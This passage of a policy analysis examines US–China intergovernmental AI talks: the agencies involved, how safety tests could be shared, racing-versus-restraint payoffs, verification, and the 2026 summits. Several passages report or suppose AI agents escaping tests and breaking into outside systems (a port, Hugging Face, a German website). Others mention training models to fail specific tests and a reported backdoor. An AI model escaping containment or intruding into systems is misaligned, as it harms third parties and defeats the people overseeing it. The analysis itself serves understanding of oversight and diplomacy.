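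If American testers found that a new model could break into the control software of power stations, they could warn the developer but could not delay the release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, has far more influence in Washington than the testers but works less closely with AI developers. The State Department could tell Beijing about the danger but could not promise that American companies would hold back the next such model, because no agency clearly controls releases.

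The Asia Society treats this as only part of the explanation and calls mistrust and strategic competition fundamental. It argues that two leaders can want cooperation and still get only "a channel rather than a process" if nobody below them can do the work. It expects a workable arrangement between the two countries to take at least one or two years, and probably to involve experts comparing tests under political supervision.

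Its account of Geneva is less convincing. The society says the channel ended with the change of American administration mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. But the two governments had failed to hold a second round before the election, and Trump's incoming team was not very interested in the subject. The US AI Safety Institute, a technical body, outlived Biden's term, though with a new name and mission. A channel run by the institute might also have survived, but with different people using it for different purposes.

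### The agencies on each side

The tables below combine the Asia Society's findings with Sheehan's guide to the Chinese bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 Beijing summit. The last column shows which bodies the governments named in their Geneva readouts.

| American body | What it can do | What it cannot do, or does poorly | Named at Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|
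| National Security Council (NSC) | Coordinate the agencies for the president | Test models | Yes |
| State Department | Negotiate, including on arms control and escalation | Test models or direct other agencies | Yes |
| Commerce Department | Test models through its AI centre, license exports through BIS | Require a developer to submit to the centre's tests | Yes |
| Treasury | Use its secretary's access to Trump and his experience of bargaining with China | Coordinate many agencies with a small AI staff | No |
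| Energy Department | Test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge in classified settings | Control releases | No |
| NSA | Assess how models could help in cyberattacks or defence | Serve easily as an opening partner for China, being an intelligence agency | No |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinate policy on cybersecurity | Cover risks such as biological weapons | No |

| Chinese body | What it can do | What it cannot do, or does poorly | Named at Geneva |
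|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Speak for China abroad | Direct stronger ministries or assess models | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration | Write binding rules and require tests before release | Draw on much experience of technical talks with foreign officials | Yes |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Coordinate AI policy between ministries | Assess the safety of frontier models | Yes |
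| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advise the leadership and fund research | Lead on AI regulation, where its role has shrunk | Yes |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Set industrial standards and oversee testing bodies | Decide questions of national security | Yes |
| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Bring the talks closer to the Party leadership | Assess models | Yes |
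| Ministry of Commerce | Use trade tools and export controls | Overrule the NDRC in sensitive cases | No |
| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Assess cyber threats and enforce security rules | Discuss much of their work with foreigners | No |
| The armed forces | Follow military uses of AI | Answer to the civilian ministries | No |

Sheehan thinks China's main weakness is that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while the powerful ones have little experience of foreigners or interest in them. For example, the Cyberspace Administration serves a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so its warnings can reach top leaders quickly, but its work is mostly domestic and ideological. Sheehan would have it lead a working group on testing, but not the whole delegation.

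The NDRC has a stronger claim to lead because, as Sheehan understands it, China's leaders asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far the country was behind the United States. The government never announced this role, so outsiders have to infer it from the order of signatures on regulations, and Sheehan says he does not know how well the coordination works. An American negotiator therefore can't rely much on the NDRC's authority.

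### Did China send only diplomats?

McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the US sent "leading technical experts" to Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's NSC, so he probably knows who went. His account closely resembles Scott Singer's.

The White House and the Chinese government both listed six Chinese bodies as taking part. Two of them, the Foreign Ministry and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission, deal mainly with diplomacy. The other four work on science, economic planning, internet regulation and industry. One of these, the Cyberspace Administration, had already made developers of public chatbots test and register their models, which no American agency had the power to do.

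Neither government has published a full list of names, so it is unclear who represented each ministry. China had about nine delegates from six bodies, so at least half of those bodies must have sent only one person. Some may have sent officials who handle their ministry's international relations and know little about how models work.

Even China's most experienced regulators, including officials who tested models for a living, might have had little to say in May 2024 about the subjects the Americans brought. According to Sheehan, the Cyberspace Administration had concentrated for years on "content security", meaning the political risks of what models write. It and the bodies under it have turned to cyberattacks, the behaviour of AI agents and extreme risks such as loss of control only in roughly the past two years.

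The choice of chair is better evidence for McGuire's view. China put its department for North America in charge, although the Foreign Ministry's arms control department normally handled international negotiations on AI, as the newsletter Geopolitechs pointed out soon after the meeting. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, much as it saw talks on climate change, while the Americans treated them as a professional exchange about risk. China may have wanted a chair who knew the Americans, but it would still have been putting that ahead of expertise in AI.

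The American team was probably better prepared for a conversation about extreme risks, since Washington had proposed the subject, but its institutional strength is easy to exaggerate. Commerce housed the AI Safety Institute, but neither readout shows whether the institute's staff attended. The institute was only a few months old and did not sign its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, until August 2024. The Energy Department had more relevant experience, but neither government listed it among the participants. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, had begun testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting in April, one month before Geneva.

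The American delegates had little authority either, because Washington had sent them only to exchange views. Biden's executive order let the Commerce Department require developers of the largest models to report their test results, but it did not let Commerce stop a release. Better experts with the same instructions might have made the seven-hour meeting more interesting, but they could not have reached an agreement.

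### New institutions without a mandate

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden ways to access a system or change what it does. It would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

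Working with China is not among the tasks on this list for CAISI. The White House could still instruct the centre to attend talks, and the Asia Society thinks any serious discussion of testing would need it. But the centre publishes critical assessments of Chinese models and looks for hidden faults in them, so Chinese officials would have some reason to wonder whether its staff had come to exchange methods or to collect material for the next assessment.

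CAISI's expertise grew faster than its standing in Washington. By June 2026 it had arrangements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But that April the White House had pushed out the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for now. A House committee was then advancing a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the administration could reshape the centre with little involvement from Congress.

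By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), a version of the same Associated Press story, describes the centre as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Closer ties to the White House might give the testers more authority, but would also make it harder to persuade anyone, in Beijing or elsewhere, that a result was purely technical.

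An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies a larger part in testing. They are to work with the centre on a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to identify models with especially advanced cyber abilities. The government encourages developers of those models to provide access up to 30 days before release. The scheme remains voluntary, and the benchmark would be difficult to share with a Chinese delegation because it is classified.

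In 2024, as the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. According to Sheehan, Chinese agencies competed for months over who would own the new body. They settled on an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris summit in February 2025.

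CnAISDA includes Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Some members test models, but the association itself does not. It is not formally part of the government, although Sheehan writes that he and others were told it comes under the NDRC. It gives foreigners someone to invite, which was much of its purpose, but its representatives cannot speak for the Chinese state.

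Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA has a public mandate to negotiate with the other. The Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety specialists even when both attended the same conferences. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has given the head of its arms control department the additional title of coordinator for AI affairs. If the ministry leads the Chinese delegation in future talks, the delegation could have a better-informed chair than in 2024.

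### How a biology test could get stuck

These divisions would matter if, for example, the United States offered to share a test so that Chinese developers could check their models too. CAISI might have a test of 200 questions, written by virologists, about practical problems in growing and handling dangerous viruses. Graders would compare a model's answers with those of trained specialists. If the model did better than most of the specialists, its developer would be expected to add safeguards before releasing it.

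Washington would first have to decide whether sharing "the test" means sharing its method or its questions and answers. The two countries could exchange the method, including who writes the questions, how graders mark them and what score counts as dangerous. Sharing the questions and answer key would be riskier, because they could show a weapon-maker which problems to expect and how to solve them. A developer could also defeat the test by training a model to fail those 200 questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. Singer recommends in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides discuss how to organise attempts to make models misbehave, but keep specialised biological knowledge to themselves.

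The proposal could then stop at several American desks:

- CAISSI can write the test but would need political approval to give it to China.
- Security agencies might object that the questions reveal too much about biological weapons or about how American testers find weaknesses.
- If the questions contain controlled technical information, BIS would have to decide whether to license the export.
- The Treasury and the State Department could present the offer, but neither could vouch for the science alone.
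- A company that had supplied some of the questions might refuse to let a rival see them.

The NNSA has dealt with a similar problem at home. It helped Anthropic build classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests about nuclear subjects, and the partners are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. A government can evidently let others learn from a sensitive project without handing over its secrets, though this is much easier with American companies than with a Chinese ministry.

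If the offer reached Beijing, Chinese negotiators would need someone to assess it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a sensible choice. It has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. But the laboratory can't make Chinese developers use an American test. Another capable member of CnAISDA, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, so sharing technical material with it would be awkward for an American agency.

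The Cyberspace Administration could make the test compulsory. A standards committee that it guides already lists biological misuse among the risks of AI, in a framework issued in 2024 and expanded in September 2025. The agency would probably have to consult the security ministries before agreeing, and they might suspect that Washington wanted to learn what Chinese models could do. The NDRC might worry about delays for Chinese companies. If any of these bodies objected, the negotiators could not simply order it to cooperate.

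China might also ask for something in return. AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports a mutual exchange of methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Beijing could reasonably ask to write half the test questions. It might also want to run them on American models, since Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system itself. US officials would see that as a request for sensitive technology. By June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export rules to bar foreign nationals from one Anthropic model, Fable 5.

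Both bureaucracies are therefore most likely to approve an offer to describe testing methods. Each country could write its own questions, test its own models and tell the other roughly what score it considered dangerous. This would be useful, particularly if one side had overlooked a kind of risk, but neither would know how honestly the other was testing.

### When leaders want a result

Presidents can overrule their agencies, and they have sometimes moved quickly on AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns on Sunday 20 September 2026 (eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026)). By the end of Xi's state visit that Friday, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). Officials had surely prepared some of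 this earlier, but neither country had closed the gap that the Asia Society described in June. In Lima, too, Biden and Xi did not need an agency that could test a frontier model to agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

McGuire cites a precedent from the Cold War, when, in his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Nine months later they had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Fear can make leaders impatient with their bureaucracies, but Kennedy and Khrushchev also had years of technical work to draw on, and the crisis gave them a reason to use it. Scientists from both sides had met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests, and the United States had created an arms control agency in 1961.

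These cases don't refute the Asia Society's argument, which is about what happens after leaders agree. A president can approve a sentence or a telephone line in an afternoon, but cannot assemble a team of trusted virologists with security clearances and a Chinese counterpart by the end of a summit. The argument is weaker if it treats the missing institutions as an accident. The society describes China's system as "fragmented by design", with Xi dividing responsibility for AI among senior leaders, and the White House chose to remove the head of CAISI and interrupt its publications. Both governments could have given their testers more authority if they had thought it important enough.

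The authority delegates need depends on what they are trying to achieve. Sheehan expects the most important measures to be domestic and doubts that either government will say, "We do X because you've promised to do it too." If he is right, a delegation of good testers who are allowed to share their findings could accomplish a fair amount without the power to make binding commitments. A promise to withhold a dangerous model would require far more authority, starting with an agency that could make a company comply.

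## Rivalry, mistrust and promises that are hard to check

Even a delegation with the right experts and full authority might refuse to promise that its country would hold back a dangerous model. If the other country secretly broke the same promise, the country that kept it would fall behind in a technology that both governments consider vital to their security. If this explanation is right, competition would have kept the talks from achieving much, regardless of who attended or what was on the agenda.

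### The cost of holding back alone

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Each government chooses whether to hold back from building more dangerous AI or to race ahead. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

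Each government does best if both hold back. If only one races, it does slightly worse than that, because it might lose control of what it built or frighten its rival into a war. But a government that holds back alone gets nothing.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a probability *p* that Beijing will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* to Washington on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If Washington puts the chance at 60 per cent, it will race, even though it thinks Beijing will probably keep its word.

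Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies it to a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that both countries would prefer not to build such a system if there were a real chance that it would lead to war, escape control or upset its maker's political system. The difficulty would then be to make each government confident enough that the other would also hold back.

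Winning alone might be worth more than that, however. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes one about autonomous weapons in which a government does best by speeding up while its rival respects the limits. In the table, this would raise the value of racing alone from 3 to, say, 5. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in both forms.

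Which form fits AI depends largely on how dangerous leaders think it is. In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he saw a prize worth winning alone. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. A leader who believed that would value winning less. But the article didn't call for a slowdown and may not reflect a change of policy.

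Leaders could also race when caution would serve them better. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns more in every round by choosing "unsafe", whatever the other player does, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Before counting that risk, two safe players can each expect 59 points over the whole race, and two unsafe players can each expect 68. Unsafe play is worse for the pair if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent (1 − 59/68). In a real race nobody knows the risk, and a government or company can see the advantage of its next release much more clearly than a disaster several releases away.

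This logic helps explain why neither government is known to have proposed a binding limit on AI development in 2024. It also fits the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which both could accept without inspections because neither wanted to do what it ruled out. It does much less to explain why the two sides did not name a contact person or set a date for a second round, since neither step would have put them at a disadvantage in the race.

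### What inspectors could check

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. The table shows how checking could replace some of the trust. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach early enough to start racing too, in which case both end up with 2. With the original numbers, Washington would then need to be only 40 per cent confident that Beijing would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 67 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of catching a breach, it would need to be about 18 per cent confident.

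Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Satellites can spot such buildings. Only a few companies make the best chips, so their sales records would help inspectors estimate how many chips each country has. Small clusters would be easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, drawing on research into locating chips and tracking data centres.

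Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer users' questions with an existing one (inference). Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while inference needs far less communication. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore let a technical body limit how fast chips can send data to one another. Existing chatbots could keep running, but large-scale training would become impractical.

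Developers might get round limits on computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the main difficulties progress in training across scattered sites and the problem of classifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to deceive inspectors. Better algorithms would also make a limit less effective. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a model that needed eight times the permitted amount today would fit under the limit in three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, and the two governments would have to agree to each reduction.

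The study still concludes that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even very soon, given "substantial political will" and some participation by the countries under inspection. But some of its best tools would have to be developed early, including chips with built-in ways to enforce rules and data centres that both sides trust. Chinese researchers already worry that American chips might contain backdoors, so Beijing would be unlikely to welcome an American enforcement device inside them. Chips made in China would need such devices too.

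Model weights are even harder to check. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Inspectors could test the copy they were shown but could not prove that no other copy existed. If they took a copy away for testing, they would have the model itself, which its developer may have spent billions of dollars to build.

Promises about military use are probably the hardest to check. Sullivan points out that a fairly clear line separates peaceful nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and that international inspectors have long experience of policing it. The same AI model, however, can help with both medical research and an attack. An inspector in a command centre would learn military secrets, and the army could install different software the next day. The draft treaty would adapt inspections to the sensitivity of each site, which is sensible but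 would probably mean the lightest inspections in the places that worry a rival most.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a deal between the two leaders would be "like a one-page document", according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. A document that short might be enough to state the promise, but the rules for inspecting whether each side kept it would take many more pages.

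### Why a warning is easier to promise

A promise to warn the other government about serious accidents requires much less trust. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. If Washington says nothing, Chinese officials may trace the intrusion to the United States and take it for an attack. A warning would be embarrassing, but it would make retaliation less likely, so Washington would have a reason to send one even if it expected Beijing to keep quiet about a similar accident of its own.

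China could also discover some breaches of this promise, because it would see the damage in its own port. Washington, however, might not discover that China had secretly trained a forbidden model until the model was in use, and by then it would be too late to catch up.

One such accident occurred in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the incident. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), she warns that governments that distrust each other may have little time to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack.

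Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, told Lim and Kok that the two sides can set up a warning system without first establishing strategic trust, as long as they acknowledge that both are vulnerable. The two governments agreed that September to set up an incident channel, which is consistent with his argument.

The incentive to warn has limits. A government can't report an accident that a company has hidden from it. It may also keep quiet about one that stayed inside a laboratory, since there is no foreign victim to discover it and a report would reveal a weakness. Even a government that wants to warn the other may be unable to reach it. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

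### American suspicions

Some Americans fear that talks would help China collect information. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May 2026 summit that a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. The disagreement does not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported the talks, while Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details.

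American officials have also alleged that China sends spies to unofficial (Track 2) talks, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The article gives no evidence for this. Whether a participant is a spy may matter less than it seems, because a Chinese professor who isn't one may still brief a ministry after the meeting, and an American professor may brief officials in Washington. Organisers can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand what participants may share.

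The fear of giving China time applies more to a slowdown than to talks. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). A meeting every few months does not slow an American laboratory down, and could do so only if Washington postponed new restrictions on China or new safety rules at home to protect the talks.

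The most specific accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among those accused, while Lim and Kok put the total at six. The agencies said that the companies hid their requests by routing them through several pathways and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

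China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, but its commerce ministry defended distillation as normal industry practice and threatened retaliation if Washington punished the companies. These replies are in tension, though a government can defend a practice in general and still deny a particular charge. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed users to its Claude model and captured the exchanges for training. It said that some of those users worked for China's armed forces and defence companies and had entered weapons plans, which would mean they had disclosed Chinese military secrets to an American company.

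The quarrel damaged hopes for the talks. American officials had wanted a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, but according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, "bolder hopes" faded on the day of the agencies' accusation. Distillation also makes restraint harder to negotiate, because American officials who believe that Chinese companies are already copying American models have less reason to trust a promise that those companies would hold back.

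### Chinese suspicions

Many Chinese commentators fear that Washington uses safety as a pretext for containment. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave such critics useful evidence on 12 September with an essay that called for the AI industry to slow down and also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei may sincerely hold both views, since he thinks a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. But by one estimate China had access to only a seventh as much computing power as the United States, so a Chinese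 official could reasonably read the essay as a request that China slow down while it was well behind.

Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state newspaper *Global Times* went further and said that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. That is hard to believe of people who had warned about runaway AI for years before Chinese models became serious rivals. Reactions in China were also more varied. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that China's technology and policy communities, much like their American counterparts, were mostly sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright.

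Chinese officials also see American AI itself as a threat. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. She worries that such measures and American restrictions on Chinese products will lead to a cycle of retaliation that undermines the dialogue. She therefore advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting.

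### Talking without trust

Some of the strongest American support for talks comes from former officials who expect China to remain a rival. Sullivan values unofficial (Track 2) discussions but thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argues that Washington can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what its weaknesses are. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand those vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (quoted in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it would confirm the fears of a Chinese official who suspected Washington wanted the talks for intelligence.

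*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", a mix of domestic measures and shared methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He thinks trust is unnecessary because detailed questions often reveal whether the other side has seriously studied a risk. For instance, if Chinese officials said they were testing for a danger, Americans could ask how the tests worked.

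Seth Center, a former official, complains that Chinese delegates read from a script, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that official talks will reveal much. McGuire, another former official, wants talks to produce agreements that somewhat constrain AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this treats the dialogue like arms control, and they would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have built some confidence.

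They are probably right about the order. Parallel measures avoid the problem in the payoff table because each government benefits from testing its own models regardless of what the other does. But this approach doesn't work for a safety measure that would seriously slow a government's own companies, because acting alone would again put that government at a disadvantage. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough as the technology advances. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September talks to address loss of control explicitly because recent incidents had made it urgent.

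A country might sometimes benefit from restraint even if its rival doesn't promise the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that showing restraint could benefit the United States because a frightened rival might otherwise start a preventive war that would be extremely damaging to both countries. This is a good argument if rivals can see the restraint, but they would still need a way to verify it.

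Several prominent Chinese experts were calling for cooperation before the May summit. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for official (Track 1) talks to resume, AI Safety in China reports. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, though neither she nor Zhao spoke for the government.

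Xiao also supports the dialogue, though she considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and would start by designating emergency contacts. She thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technology, and she criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left Washington to propose many of the topics. Other Chinese scholars are less hopeful. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected the September summit to produce little more than a statement of principles and thought a joint working group might need "some accident or crisis" first.

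## The talks of 2026 in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen

The second attempt at government talks on AI took place at three summits in 2026 and in one session between Bessent and He Lifeng.

### Why Washington wanted to talk again

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the announcement the turning point for the movement to restart the talks. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems against attacks Mythos had made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

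The two countries therefore had different reasons to worry. Chinese banks use some of the same software as American ones, so they had some of the same flaws to fix and less help in finding them. In a Reuters report of 4 September, carried by ThePrint, a source said American officials feared a Chinese equivalent of Mythos that could carry out cyberattacks, and also wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models. Reuters also reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Reuters it was "now or never" for talks between the two countries.

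The Mythos explanation fits the dates, since the Beijing summit began just over five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It also fits the fact that mainly the American position changed. In Busan the previous October, only China had publicly shown interest in cooperating on AI. The summit itself probably helped too, because officials preparing one look for things the presidents can agree on, and an agreement to hold talks is easy to reach. But without Mythos, Trump's officials would have had to propose talks on a subject that several of them had recently mocked.

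### Beijing, 14–15 May

Trump doubted in a Fox News interview that competitors could agree on guardrails, but he also said "we want to have some guardrails", according to the transcript published by Geopolitechs. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping models from non-state actors.

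On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, formally announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. He gave no date or agenda and did not name the agencies that would lead it. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then. Soon afterwards, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, presented AI as a possible area of cooperation. Zhu interviewed experts who wanted immediate action on the risks.

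Bessent did not explain what his protocol would require, and its stated aim would have been much harder for China to achieve than for the United States. A criminal group can obtain a powerful model by stealing its weights, buying access under a false name or, if the developer has published the weights, downloading it. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so for them the protocol would mostly have meant better security and stricter customer checks. Almost all Chinese models are open, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, and a user who downloads one can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. To keep powerful models from non-state actors, China would have had to stop publishing its most capable ones.

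MacCarthy and Schonander advised Washington not to ask for this. They expected Beijing to see the request as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies in the name of safety. The request would also have been inconsistent, because the United States places no restrictions on its own open models and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them. The two governments' September texts on AI do not use the word "protocol" or mention non-state actors.

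### Four months of preparation

In July Reuters reported that the talks would be in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Four of its sources said Bessent would lead the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Triolo did not expect a first meeting to solve any major problem. He thought the delegations might try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

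It was less clear who would lead for China. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who sits on the seven-member committee at the top of the Communist Party. They worried that such a senior politician would turn a technical exchange into a political one. They advised matching him with an American of suitable rank and bringing technical experts from the main agencies.

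Chinese officials confirmed almost nothing about the talks in advance. When a reporter asked on 7 September about talks in the coming weeks, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*).

The delegations met 128 days after the Beijing summit, while the Geneva talks took place 181 days after the Woodside summit. The governments saved some time by using an existing channel.

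### New York, 20 September

Bessent and He met on a Sunday, with US trade representative Jamieson Greer, for the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. AI was one of several subjects. A Xinhua report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), devotes only its last sentence to AI, stating that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

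Bessent disclosed slightly more. He called the day a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" and said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). They had discussed how to set up a formal dialogue on AI. Berkowitz reported that Bessent had concentrated on creating the incident channel. Much of the AI session therefore seems to have been about arranging later contacts. Triolo had expected the delegations to try to define a frontier model as well, but neither government has published a definition.

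Four days later He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, listed the main subjects of the wider round, according to Global Times: earlier trade agreements, mutual tariff reductions, the new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangement the two sides had reached in Kuala Lumpur. Chip controls were not on the list, and Bessent did not mention them in his remarks either.

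In Geneva the Chinese delegation had protested against American restrictions, and the foreign ministry had said so publicly. The commerce ministry routinely objects to export controls, so its silence in September was probably deliberate. Beijing had a good reason to avoid a public quarrel that week, because Xi was about to arrive for a state visit. He Lifeng may still have complained about chips in private, since neither government has announced an agreement to keep the subject out of the talks.

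### Washington, 23–25 September

On the morning of his main talks with Xi, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", in a statement reported by Bloomberg and quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But his own officials were discussing guardrails with China, according to the headline of Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

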